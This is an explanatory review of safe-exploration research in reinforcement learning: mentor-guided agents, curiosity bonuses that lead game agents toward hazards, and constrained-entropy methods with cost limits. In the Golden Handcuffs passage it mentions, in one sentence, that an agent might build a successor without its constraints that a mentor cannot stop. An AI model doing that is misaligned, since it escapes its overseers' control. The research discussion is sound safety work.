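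Another reader, Wei Dai, asked why agents shouldn't be Bayes-optimal, that is, maximize expected reward under their current beliefs. The standard model of such an agent is Hutter's AIXI, an idealization that starts by assigning some probability to every computable environment. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, because it may stop exploring once further exploration would no longer raise its expected reward.

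Cohen and colleagues give an example with a simpler Bayesian agent and a discount factor of 0.9. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to that step never coming. Trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, more than the safe action's 0.5. If the second action still gives 0 at step 100, the agent assigns only a 1 in 103 chance to the reward ever becoming 1. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries the action again, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to keep trying it.

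Cohen replied to Wei Dai that a Bayes-optimal agent makes the trade-off less badly, but that where it ends up depends on its prior, its initial beliefs. Leike and Hutter had constructed a "dogmatic" prior under which the agent expects zero reward forever if it departs from a given policy, so it never explores as long as that policy's expected reward stays above a small threshold. To reduce this problem, Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) suggests adding an exploration component to AIXI, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, but both proposals add the kind of exploration that the theorem shows to be dangerous.

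A small experiment illustrates how much depends on the prior. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, gave agents a choice between two arms, one paying out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm also carried a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000. With 99% of worlds risky, the shares of runs that ended in catastrophe were:

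| Agent | Believed 99% of worlds were risky | Believed 1% were risky |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, always takes the arm it rates best | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Bayesian with Thompson sampling | 7.5% | 64.5% |

Thompson sampling nearly doubled the catastrophe rate when the prior was right, but a wrong prior raised the first agent's rate sixteenfold. Most of that harm came from exploitation, since the trapped arm also looked like the best one. A third agent assumed the worst about whether the world was risky, so it needed no prior on that question, and it had catastrophes in 4.0% of runs. In worlds that were 99% safe, however, its caution lost it about 39.6 units of reward in a typical run, almost as much as choosing the worse arm every time would have. The Bayesian agent with the right prior lost 0.4.

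Lowering the standard therefore does not make unaided exploration safe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reduce the difficulty to a choice between two actions, where one leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result unless mistakes are recoverable or the agent has prior knowledge or outside help. Rohin Shah, replying to Cohen's post, described a middle course based on prior knowledge. People try unfamiliar foods because they are unsure of the taste but confident that the food won't poison them. An agent with a good model could likewise explore only where it is confident that nothing permanent can go wrong, though Shah noted that this is quite different from the usual exploration in reinforcement learning.

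### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues chose to rely on outside help. Their agent, Mentee, maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs and never explores on its own initiative. Instead, it sometimes hands control to a mentor, which might be a person or a program. The mentor must be one that can be trusted not to cause the disasters in question, but it doesn't have to be an expert.

The agent keeps beliefs about the environment and about the mentor's policy, and it defers more often when it expects to learn more about either. At each step, it hands over control with probability

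β = Σₘ Σₖ [1 / (m²(m + 1))] · min{1, (η/m) Vₘ,ₖ},

where m runs over all possible lengths of a demonstration and k from 0 to m − 1. Vₘ,ₖ is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring, and η sets its overall eagerness to learn. The weights in square brackets add up to 1, with half the total on single-step demonstrations. With η = 0.1, an expected gain of 1 bit from a single step therefore adds 0.5 × 0.1, or five percentage points, to the probability. Including demonstrations that could have begun a few steps earlier gives a longer one a chance to run to its end.

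Cohen and colleagues prove two results for agents with a bounded horizon whose initial beliefs have finite entropy and give some weight to the truth. First, β tends to 0. If β exceeded some fixed positive level infinitely often, the mentor would supply an infinite amount of information, but finite entropy means there is only a finite amount to learn. Second, Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and may exceed it because Mentee can put what it has learned to better use.

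The experiment tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.75. The mentor had access to the trap locations and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than its mentor, Inq, BayesExp and the Thompson sampling agent, while deferring to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. The comparison did not include a Bayesian agent that maximized expected reward without a mentor, so it doesn't show how much of Mentee's advantage came from the mentor and how much came from exploring less.

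The guarantees are also weaker than they first appear. Cohen and colleagues say that only Mentee's exploration is safe. While exploiting, it may misjudge an unfamiliar situation and destroy itself. The second result compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current position, so the guarantee still holds if Mentee has fallen into a trap, because the mentor could do no better there. Plaut and colleagues criticize this kind of comparison because it counts an agent that has ended up in "Hell" as a success.

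### Stronger guarantees with a mentor

Later work has tried to close both gaps. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) first proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm that asks its mentor for help at a rate tending to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could have avoided one with certainty. This holds even when what is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. They then added the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family simple enough to learn. With this assumption and certain further conditions on the inputs, the agent's rate of asking for help and its total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor both tend to zero.

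The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues adds reward and compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state but follows a separate path, so a trapped agent no longer counts as successful. The agent's average shortfall per step still tends to zero, but its total shortfall over T steps can grow in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Cutting the bound on the average shortfall tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps with one dimension, and 10²² times as many with ten.

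*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) returns to general computable environments and addresses the danger during exploitation. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's initial beliefs allow for rewards as low as −L. After long experience of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and much to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, this happens if the agent sees a 1 in 500 chance of receiving −L forever. Mentors also take control at random moments to explore, with a probability that falls to 1% by the millionth step.

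If a short program can recognize a catastrophe, a large enough L ensures that the agent never causes it before a mentor does. Each bit added to that program doubles the L required. The agent avoids beneficial novelties just as strongly, so it may never achieve anything its mentors cannot. The agent also cannot be computed exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen warn that it might build a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor may be unable to stop.

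## Simulated agents with no safety signal

Cohen and colleagues proved what must eventually happen to an idealized agent that never stops exploring, but their theorem can't be used to estimate how often accidents happen to the agents that researchers train. The evidence on those agents comes from simulations, mostly video games, in which they received a curiosity bonus and usually no separate penalty for danger. Some sought out hazards, while others learned to stay alive without being rewarded for it.

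### The RND agent and the skull

Burda and colleagues trained agents with both game points and the RND bonus. Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in *Montezuma's Revenge*, it often stayed close to things that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Agents in *Pitfall!* behaved similarly.

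Burda and colleagues tentatively suggest that this happens because dangerous states are hard to reach, so the agent has experienced few of them compared with safe ones. RND's predictor network has therefore had little training on them, and its error, which is the bonus, stays high. If this is right, the habit should fade, because every visit also trains the predictor. Movement may also contribute. The skull moves and the bridges appear and disappear, so the agent sees many combinations of its own position and theirs. A test with a motionless hazard could separate the effects of danger and movement, but the researchers report no such test.

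The agent also had little to lose by dying. By this stage it expected few further points in the current game, and its return from the bonus was non-episodic, so that return included bonuses earned after death.

The RND bonus could even reward an agent for dying. Burda and colleagues plotted the bonus over one game in which the agent passed through 17 rooms. They link four spikes to losing a life and eight to narrowly escaping an enemy, compared with three for passing a difficult obstacle. The largest spike came when the agent first picked up a torch. The spikes at death do not mean that the agent was trying to die, since it chooses actions based on the sum of all later bonuses, not just the next one.

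This remark only describes what the researchers saw on screen. They did not count how often the agent died while playing with the skull, or compare it with an agent trained without the bonus. Jumping over a skull repeatedly takes skill, so the agent may rarely have died doing it. The remark is good evidence that a curiosity bonus can draw a competent agent towards danger, but not that the agent comes to harm there more often.

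### Counting deaths on a grid of lava and ice

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compared several intrinsic rewards in the same environment and counted deaths. The environment is a grid of floor, walls, ice and lava. Falling into the lava kills the agent and ends the episode. On ice, the agent slips and cannot control where it ends up. The agent starts in the upper right corner and has to leave through a narrow gap between walls and lava. From there it can reach a larger area at the bottom right, either by a shortcut across the ice or by a longer, more reliable route.

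The researchers tried five rewards: novelty (the −log d(s) of the maximum-entropy methods, computed from visit counts), information gain, empowerment, the sum of the last two, and their product. None of them contains a term for lava. The simpler of their two agents, the tabular agent, keeps a table that counts where each action has led from each position and direction. It ran for 10,000 steps with each reward, and the researchers repeated this five times.

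The agent that sought only information gain discovered the most states, but it often died. It kept returning to the ice to learn to predict its own slips, and from there it slid into the lava. The agent that sought only empowerment stayed where it started and never died. The agent that sought the sum of the two explored most of the grid and kept off the ice once it had learned that it had no control there. It discovered more states per death than the agent that sought only information gain.

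Ice attracts an information-seeking agent because its outcomes take so long to learn. In the tabular agent's model, one step across ordinary floor is nearly enough to learn where that step leads. But if an ice square has sent the agent left five times and right five times, one more slip to the left still raises the estimated probability of going left from 50% to about 55%, so the agent still has something to learn. The information gain shrinks with experience, as it should in theory, but by the time it is small, the agent may have fallen into the lava many times.

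The ratio of discoveries to deaths can be misleading. An agent that discovers 200 states and dies 20 times has the same ratio as one that discovers 50 and dies five times. Using the ratio also makes sense only if the agent can restart after each death. A robot that cannot restart gets only what it discovers before its first death, and two agents with equal ratios may differ widely in how much they discover by then.

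The layout also matters. Mantiuk and colleagues put lava near the ice, so avoiding places where actions had uncertain results was a good way to avoid dying. If the ice had been surrounded by floor, the same caution would have reduced the agent's exploration without preventing any deaths. Empowerment is therefore a useful substitute for a safety signal to the extent that danger and loss of control occur in the same places.

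A single objective gave a similar balance in Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's grid with two food sources. Their MOP agent could store 30 units of energy and used one at each step. It varied its actions and travelled between the food sources when it had more than about 15 units, and headed for food when it had less. But it had an advantage over the agents on the lava grid because it planned with a model in which death already had no value, while they had to learn what the lava did.

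### A learned model in harmful and harmless worlds

Mantiuk and colleagues ran the lava grid again with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a compressed model of its environment from images. The agent saw only part of the grid at a time and trained for a million steps. The pattern was similar but weaker. With empowerment alone, the agent explored all of its starting room but never got through the gap. Combining empowerment with information gain still helped, though less than it had with the tabular agent.

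They then built four simpler kinds of world. Two were harmful, with lava or balls that brought a penalty, and two were harmless. In each pair, one world was predictable and the other had randomly placed walls or balls. They first trained the agent on intrinsic reward alone, then tested it in new worlds of the same kind, where it received only the task reward.

Novelty and information gain prepared the agent well in the predictable worlds, while empowerment did better in the random ones. The combined rewards generally did at least as well as either part alone. These results are for task reward, which includes penalties in the harmful worlds, rather than for the number of deaths.

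The agents' behaviour during the first phase helps explain the scores. In the harmless random world, the agent that sought information gain saw many different images but rarely reached the goal, because it kept watching walls that moved at random. In the predictable worlds, the empowerment agent settled in open areas far from walls and lava, or near its starting point. In the random worlds it kept moving, since standing still no longer preserved its control. The novelty agent explored the least, because small details of its learned states kept changing and it could earn novelty without going anywhere.

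Information gain failed here partly because the researchers used an approximation of it. For DreamerV3, they computed it as the difference between the model's estimate of the current state before and after seeing the latest image. A ball that moves at random makes this difference large even if the model already knows how the ball behaves, in which case true information gain would be zero. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against this common approximation than against an agent that could compute true information gain.

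### Games in which death is boring

Curiosity has also kept agents alive. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward and no signal that an episode had ended. The paper describes death as "just another transition" for such an agent, which it should avoid only if what follows is boring.

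They had a good reason for removing the signal. If curiosity bonuses had stopped at death, the agents might have learned to survive just to keep collecting them, and nobody could have told whether curiosity about the game itself had any effect. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive, and nothing after death, already scores well in some games, such as *Breakout*.

The agents avoided dying anyway, because death sent them back to the beginning of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. As more bricks disappear, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict. Losing the last life restores the complete wall, so a curious agent does best by keeping the ball in play, and it collects points as a by-product.

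Similarly, in a version of *Pong* where curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies grew longer until the emulator malfunctioned. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent discovered 11 levels and defeated bosses, which it could hardly have done without learning to survive. An earlier paper, *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), reported that an agent trained only on curiosity could cross a significant part of the first level. In a maze built from the game *Doom*, a curious agent learned to walk along corridors instead of bumping into walls.

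The large-scale study measured game scores rather than deaths, and an agent can score highly without surviving long. Curious agents using the kind of features ICM uses scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In some others, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent could do worse than a random one. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often works because game designers arrange for skilled players to keep meeting new things. People don't design warehouses or kitchens that way, so the result is weak evidence about robots in those places.

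### When the accident is the novelty

Berseth and colleagues found the opposite. Their simulated human figures jumped off a cliff when given a novelty bonus. They also jumped off a pedestal where they had to keep their balance while random forces pushed them and objects flew at them. In two scenes from *Doom* where enemies throw fireballs, agents with the bonus took more damage as training went on.

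Berseth and colleagues explain the difference by how stable the environment is. In a stable environment, little changes unless the agent acts, so finding new states takes skill, while in an unstable one new states arise whatever the agent does. To test this, they estimated how much more state entropy an agent gets from the RND bonus than from acting at random. The difference was 30.8 in the Atari game *Gravitar* and 17.2 in *Berzerk*, but only 1.5 in *Tetris*, with a spread of 2.7, and slightly below zero in both *Doom* scenes. An agent that can get as much variety by acting at random gains little novelty from learning to dodge.

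Adding a curiosity bonus generally made agents do much worse, even when the game's own reward gave them a reason to survive. Berseth and colleagues tested this in *Tetris*, where the reward is −1 when the player dies and 0 otherwise, and in one of the *Doom* scenes. A small penalty for dying does not help much if the bonus for creating disorder is larger.

In another of their tests, though, curiosity helped an agent escape. Enemies chased it through a house with a safe room at the far end, and the doors were in different places each time. An agent that sought only familiar states did not explore enough to find the room. When the researchers added a count-based bonus, it found the room and learned to go there. Searching for the doors increased the agent's surprise at first but greatly reduced it later.

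The *Breakout* player and the figure on the cliff followed much the same kind of reward, but they had different experiences after a failure. Losing in *Breakout* always leads back to the same wall of bricks, while a body with many joints can fall differently each time. Whether a curious agent avoids an accident therefore depends on how new the accident and its aftermath look to the agent, not on how severe the damage is. A robot that knocks over a shelf, for example, sees a scene it has never seen before.

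### Longer and shorter lives in *NetHack*

*The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) makes a larger comparison using *NetHack*, a dungeon game that generates new levels each time it is played and has hundreds of kinds of monsters, items and traps. The researchers trained some agents with a task reward alone and others with a smaller RND bonus added to it. Agents trained with the bonus alone made no significant progress through the dungeon, so the game is not a useful test of pure curiosity.

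In five of the tasks, agents almost never reached a finish that would end the episode, so its length is a rough measure of how long the character lived. These are the average lengths in steps over the last 1,000 episodes, first without the RND bonus and then with it:

| Task | Monk | Tourist | Valkyrie | Wizard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 1,254 → 1,102 | 423 → 404 | 1,713 → 1,421 | 1,181 → 808 |
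| Collect gold | 947 → 1,006 | 788 → 816 | 1,032 → 998 | 780 → 789 |
| Raise the game score | 932 → 863 | 795 → 490 | 908 → 857 | 615 → 585 |
| Uncover the map | 838 → 924 | 580 → 598 | 852 → 1,021 | 735 → 719 |
| Find the Oracle | 876 → 967 | 674 → 811 | 1,323 → 1,353 | 742 → 791 |

Characters with the bonus lived longer in ten of the 20 comparisons and died sooner in the other ten, though several of the differences are small. All four characters died sooner in two of the tasks, eating and raising the game score. In the eating task, the wizard's life was almost a third shorter. This task is the most directly tied to survival because it rewards staying fed, and an agent that spends its time looking for new things may eat less.

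An agent can also die sooner because it gets further. When the tourist played for the game score, the bonus shortened its life from 795 steps to 490 but raised its average score from 11 to 219. The average dungeon level it reached also rose from 1.1 to 2.6, and deeper levels contain more dangerous monsters. Whether the bonus made this agent reckless or just more capable depends on how much the score is worth compared with a life.

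Deaths in a simulator do little harm, so researchers can compare bonuses under identical conditions and observe accidents too rare to study on physical machines. The researchers used up 863,918,816 simulated heroes before publication and pay tribute to them in their acknowledgements. But the table covers only the last episodes of training, so it leaves out the deaths from which the agents learned. For a robot, those are the accidents that would matter first. Agents in *NetHack*, for example, learned by trial and error to kick open locked doors, although a kick that hits a wall reduces health and can kill.

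Simulators also record only the damage that someone has programmed into them. The studies in this section count deaths, falls and hits to the agent, but hardly any harm to its surroundings. The closest they come to measuring such harm is a *NetHack* task in which the agent has to reach a staircase with its pet, a kitten or a small dog, beside it. The pet can die or fall through a trap door on the way. RND raised the success rate for all four characters, including from 62% to 74% for the monk and from 26% to 49% for the tourist. The reward depended on the pet, so the agent had a reason to look after it. But an episode could also fail because the pet had wandered off or the agent never found the stairs, so the higher success rate does not show that fewer pets died.

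## Simulated agents with a limit on safety cost

The agents that explored *Doom*, *NetHack* and the grid of lava and ice mostly had no signal for danger except its effect on their later rewards. Several researchers have instead combined an exploration reward with a constrained Markov decision process, which caps the expected safety cost at a limit d. They could then compare explorers with and without the limit to measure how much it reduces coverage.

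### Constrained Entropy Maximization

Yang and Spaan based their algorithm, Constrained Entropy Maximization (CEM), on MEPOL, which raises a nearest-neighbour estimate of state entropy. The agent gets no task reward. CEM looks for the policy π that maximizes

H(π) subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d,

where H(π) is the state entropy over an episode of T steps. It combines entropy and cost in a single objective:

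H(π) − ω (E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] − d).

The safety weight ω, a Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost, measured in entropy. At a price of zero, CEM is ordinary entropy maximization. At a high price, the agent gives up coverage to avoid unsafe steps. Nobody knows the right price in advance, so CEM adjusts it during training. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes (20 in the experiments) and records the states and costs.
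2. CEM works out the average total cost per episode, C, and changes the weight to max(0, ω + λ(C − d)), where λ is a small learning rate.
3. Using the same batch, CEM adjusts the policy to raise the estimated entropy and lower the cost, with ω setting the balance. It stops when the new state distribution has moved a set distance from the old one.
4. CEM discards the batch, and the next round begins.

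Suppose the limit is 25 and λ is 0.01, as in two of the experiments. If the average cost per episode is 125, ω rises by 1 in that round. If the average cost then drops to 15, ω falls by 0.1 per round. ω stops changing when the average cost equals the limit, or when ω reaches zero because the agent stays below the limit anyway. In the ten-state example with at most 20 of 1,000 steps in the hazard, ω would settle at about 0.0017 nats per unsafe step, the amount of entropy one more such step would add.

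CEM measures cost in two ways. It updates ω using the undiscounted total, because the limit applies to that total. These totals vary a lot between long episodes, which would make policy updates noisy, so CEM uses discounted costs in the third step, when it changes the policy. The two measures roughly agree when an episode is much longer than 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Episodes in the experiments lasted between 300 and 1,200 steps.

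### Five environments

Yang gives the exact limits in a doctoral dissertation that contains the same experiments. Each unsafe step costs 1:

| Environment | What is unsafe | State variables | Steps per episode | Limit | Limit as share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicNav | A hazard in the middle of a flat area | 2 | 1,200 | 10 | 0.8% |
| MountainCar | Driving too far to the left | 2 | 400 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
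| CartPole | Moving the cart out of its permitted region | 4 | 300 | 5 | 1.7% |
| PointGoal | Entering any of eight hazards | 36 | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| CarButton | Wrong buttons, moving obstacles and fixed hazards | 56 | 500 | 25 | 5% |

Yang and Spaan compared CEM with three other methods, running each with ten random seeds. The first, MEPOL, does not account for cost. The other two were versions of soft actor-critic with an adjustable safety weight like CEM's. One maximized only policy entropy, and the other also received a reward for being far from previously visited states.

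MEPOL explored strongly in all five environments but did not keep to the cost limits. Heat maps of its final policies in the three simpler environments show that it covered the dangerous areas along with the safe ones. Both versions of soft actor-critic ended up safe in every environment. They raised state entropy considerably in MountainCar and CartPole, but not in BasicNav, PointGoal or CarButton. The novelty reward generally helped, but even with it the agent did not visit much of the safe area in BasicNav and CartPole. Only CEM finished with both wide coverage and an average cost within the limit.

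MEPOL's results are the most direct evidence for the criticism that entropy maximization ignores safety. They don't show that entropy maximization draws an agent to danger in particular, and Yang and Spaan chose environments where the hazards were easy to reach.

The comparison between CEM and soft actor-critic is harder to interpret. In the three simpler environments, CEM's policy networks had two layers of 300 units, while the soft actor-critic networks had two layers of 32, so part of the gap may come from network size. CEM also directly optimizes the entropy estimate that the researchers used to score all the methods. The heat maps, which don't depend on that estimate, support the same ranking.

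### A safe explorer as a guide

Yang and Spaan then tested whether a safe exploration policy helps an agent learn a task. They used a framework from *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023). In this framework, a guide policy trained without any task reward helps a student policy learn the task. The student imitates the guide closely while its behaviour is unsafe and less closely as it improves. The guide can also take control when the student starts to take unsafe actions and keep it until the danger has passed.

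The tasks were to reach a goal in PointGoal and to press the right button in CarButton. With a MEPOL guide, the student soon earned high rewards, but it was not noticeably safer than an agent learning from scratch. A guide that maximized policy entropy under the limit kept the student completely safe, but the student earned less than the agent learning from scratch. With a CEM guide, the student earned high rewards quickly and stayed safe during training. Yang and Spaan give these results only as curves, which show average cost per episode on a scale of up to 60.

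The MEPOL guide was at a disadvantage on safety because the researchers switched off its ability to take control from the student. This was reasonable because an unsafe guide would be no use in an emergency, but it means the test doesn't show how much of the CEM student's safety came from imitation and how much from its guide's interventions.

Yang and colleagues train the guide in a simulator or laboratory where unsafe steps are allowed, so that accidents during exploration happen where they do no harm. They prove that a guide that is safe there remains safe in the real task, provided that the training environment reproduces everything that affects the safety cost and has a limit at least as strict. Designers lose this protection if they have no such environment or if their simulator leaves out a hazard.

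### A penalty that does not swing

An adjustable safety weight can make training unstable. While the weight is too low, the agent exceeds the limit, so the weight rises. The agent retreats, the weight falls, and the cycle starts again. Wolf and colleagues observed such swings in an earlier method by Ying and colleagues, which also maximizes entropy under a limit. They did not test CEM. Their own algorithm, the Policy Gradient Penalty method, replaces the adjustable weight with a fixed penalty. It maximizes

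H − β · max(0, E[cost] − limit)²,

where H is the entropy of state-action pairs and β is a number that the designer chooses. An agent within the limit pays nothing. Beyond the limit, doubling the excess quadruples the penalty.

The penalty is so small near the limit that the best policy still slightly exceeds it. In the ten-state example, with a limit of 20 steps in the hazard and the excess measured as a share of time, the best policy would spend about 54 steps there for β = 10, 27 for β = 100 and 21 for β = 1,000. A larger β enforces the limit more exactly but slows learning.

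In each round, the agent runs a batch of episodes. From these the algorithm estimates d(s,a), the share of time spent taking action a in state s, and the excess cost. For an ordinary cost function c, it then gives each state-action pair the reward

r(s,a) = −log d(s,a) − 2β · excess · c(s,a),

and takes one step towards a policy that earns more of it. The first term is the familiar reward for rare visits. The second lowers the reward wherever there is a cost, but only while the agent is over the limit.

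### Why the final policy matters

When neural network policies were trained to maximize entropy under a safety cost limit, earlier guarantees applied to the average cost of all the policies produced during training. Suppose the limit is 25 and training alternates between a policy with a safety cost of 35 and one with a safety cost of 15. The average meets the limit, but an engineer who stops training at a random moment has an even chance of getting the policy that exceeds it by 10. Averaging the two networks' parameters does not solve this, because the resulting network may not behave like an average of the two. The engineer could store both policies and toss a coin to choose one before each run, as in the mixtures of Hazan and colleagues. This meets the limit on average, but half the runs would still use the policy with a safety cost of 35.

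Wolf and colleagues prove that the last policy their method produces has expected entropy within ε of the best value achievable under the limit, and an expected excess cost of at most ε. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, a suitable form of policy, and at least one policy that satisfies the limit. It also assumes strong duality, which holds automatically when the limit applies to an ordinary expected cost. The bound on the number of episodes needed grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies it by about 64. Wolf and colleagues consider this bound too pessimistic, and their grid-world experiments worked with batches of only eight episodes.

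The grid world has four holes in the centre. Each step in a hole has a safety cost of 50, every other step has a cost of −0.001, and the expected total must not exceed zero. This allows the agent to spend about one step in 50,000 in a hole. The agent explored the holes when there was no penalty but avoided them when there was one, and its entropy was then only slightly below the unconstrained maximum.

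In a second test, a cart on a track carried a hanging pole, and the cost was the distance by which the cart strayed more than two units from the centre. To reach most of the possible states, the agent had to swing the pole up, which takes quick movements of the cart. Wolf and colleagues then checked the policies from the last part of training, 1,000 rounds for the grid and 500 for the cart. These are the shares that met each standard:

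| Test and standard | Penalty method | Method of Ying and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, at most 0.1 over the limit | 97.2% | 65.3% |
| Grid, at most 0.01 over the limit | 92.4% | 51.0% |
| Cart, at most 0.1 over the limit | 96.9% | 70.0% |
| Cart, at most 0.01 over the limit | 94.5% | 53.3% |
| Cart, pole swung up for more than 60 steps | 86.1% | 41.6% |

The penalty method was therefore safer and explored better, even though the researchers had tuned the other method's settings. The proof doesn't cover the cart, because the cart has infinitely many possible states, and the cart results come from five training runs. Even in the grid, more than 7% of the late policies exceeded the limit by more than 0.01.

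Later policies also moved the cart right up to the permitted boundary, because the extra room let the agent raise the pole sooner. An agent that maximizes entropy tends to use all the cost it is allowed. If the designer sets the limit at the point where real damage begins, the agent will operate with no margin for error.

The choice of β mattered less than the theory suggests. In the grid world, raising β from 0.005 to 100 lengthened training from about 2,200 rounds to 10,000, but the final entropy hardly changed once β was large enough to enforce the limit. But the right range depends on the units of cost. When Wolf and colleagues lowered the cost of a hole from 50 to 2, they needed a larger β to get similar results.

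The same method can also limit how far the agent departs from a reference policy. In a third test, the agent moved a point around a square, and the reference policy always steered the point to the centre. The constraint capped the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agent's distribution of visits and that of the reference policy. As the researchers raised the cap from 2 to 200, the agent covered the square more evenly. This approach needs no cost function, but it makes the agent safe only if the reference policy is safe and the cap is tight.

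### Policy entropy under a strict limit

The difference between the two kinds of entropy matters more with several agents. In *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) simulated teams of rovers that had to gather at points of interest without colliding. A point counted as observed only if enough rovers were there at once. The agents had a safety weight that rose and fell as in CEM, and in one test the researchers set a strict limit of 2 on collision cost.

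Six rovers that also maximized policy entropy performed worst. They kept exceeding the limit, so their safety weights grew without bound. Random actions make a strict limit hard to meet, even for agents that plan well. If randomness alone gave a rover a 5% chance of colliding at each step, it would average four collisions in an 80-step episode, twice the limit.

Rovers without an entropy term had the lowest safety cost but struggled with the task, because they explored too little to discover how to cooperate. In two of the researchers' other simulations, agents trained without a reward for new observations at first learned to avoid collisions by standing still, and later failed the task. Rovers that maximized observation entropy (state entropy computed from what each agent observes) had slightly more collisions than those without an entropy term but did far better at the task. When the task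 needed four rovers at each point and the limit was looser, the three methods had similar safety costs.

In larger tests with six to ten rovers, agents with the observation bonus did about as well as agents with no safety limit, with roughly half the safety cost. A single limit for the whole team worked better than separate limits when there were more rovers.

The result supports the view that an agent can explore widely without acting erratically, but it doesn't test observation entropy alone. In the rover tasks, Aydeniz and colleagues multiplied the bonus by the value of the points of interest, so the bonus also gave the agents information about where to look. Policy entropy is still commonly used with safety limits. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), for example, adds it to the reward and enforces the limit with the same kind of rising and falling weight.

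### What a cost limit leaves out

The designer's cost function can easily leave something out. In PointGoal, the robot is supposed to avoid a vase as well as the eight hazards. The configuration in Yang's dissertation turns on a cost for the hazards but not for the vase, so hitting the vase apparently adds no cost. CEM would then meet the limit even if the robot knocked over the vase.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes such constraints as generally "soft" because the limit applies only to the expected cost. In PointGoal, a robot could avoid every hazard in 95% of its episodes and spend all 500 steps of each remaining episode inside one. Its average cost would be 25, so it would count as safe.

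CEM and the penalty method limit only the mean cost. Yang's dissertation proposes a stricter measure, conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst episodes, for example the worst 5%. For this robot, that average is 500, far above the limit. The agent has to estimate the distribution of costs to use this measure, and Yang tried two ways. The simpler one assumes a bell curve, which may underestimate the danger. A bell curve with the same mean and spread as this robot's costs would put the average of the worst 5% at about 250, half the true figure. The other estimates the distribution piece by piece and leads to more cautious behaviour.

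*Guardian* (2025) replaces the limit on average safety cost with an external rule that marks each action in each state as allowed or forbidden. The agent maximizes reward and policy entropy using only the allowed actions, so no run can break the rule. But someone has to supply the rule, and Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexample shows that judging each action separately cannot always distinguish a safe policy from an unsafe one.

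### Breaking the limit while learning

CEM raises its safety weight only after the cost of a batch of episodes exceeds the limit, so it learns to respect the limit partly by exceeding it. In Yang's tests of CEM with different settings in BasicNav, the limit was 10, but the plots' axes for average cost per episode go up to 250, 300 or 400. This suggests that early versions of the policy exceeded the limit many times over. Yang and colleagues say that soft actor-critic with an adjustable weight also exceeds the limit while learning, and finds a safe policy only at the end of training.

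*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) identifies another cause. An agent trying to reduce its cost picks the action with the lowest estimated cost, which is often an action whose cost it has underestimated. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower estimate is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. The agent therefore underestimates the danger, and the error spreads as it uses these estimates to judge earlier actions. Gao and colleagues tested two established algorithms and found that estimated costs were consistently below actual costs during training.

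Their remedy, MICE, works like a curiosity bonus in reverse. The agent keeps a memory of unsafe states it has recently visited and adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them. This cost is based on a pseudo-count, so it grows with the number of similar states in memory. A correction reduces it if the agent begins to overestimate danger. On eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, MICE greatly reduced violations during training while earning rewards similar to those of other methods. In four running tasks, it never exceeded the limit.

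An agent can stay under the limit of 25 and still take some unsafe steps, and a MICE agent normally has to visit unsafe states before it can store them in its memory. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data where such visits would be too expensive, as in autonomous driving. They also note that their simulators measure safety costs without error, which real sensors may not do.

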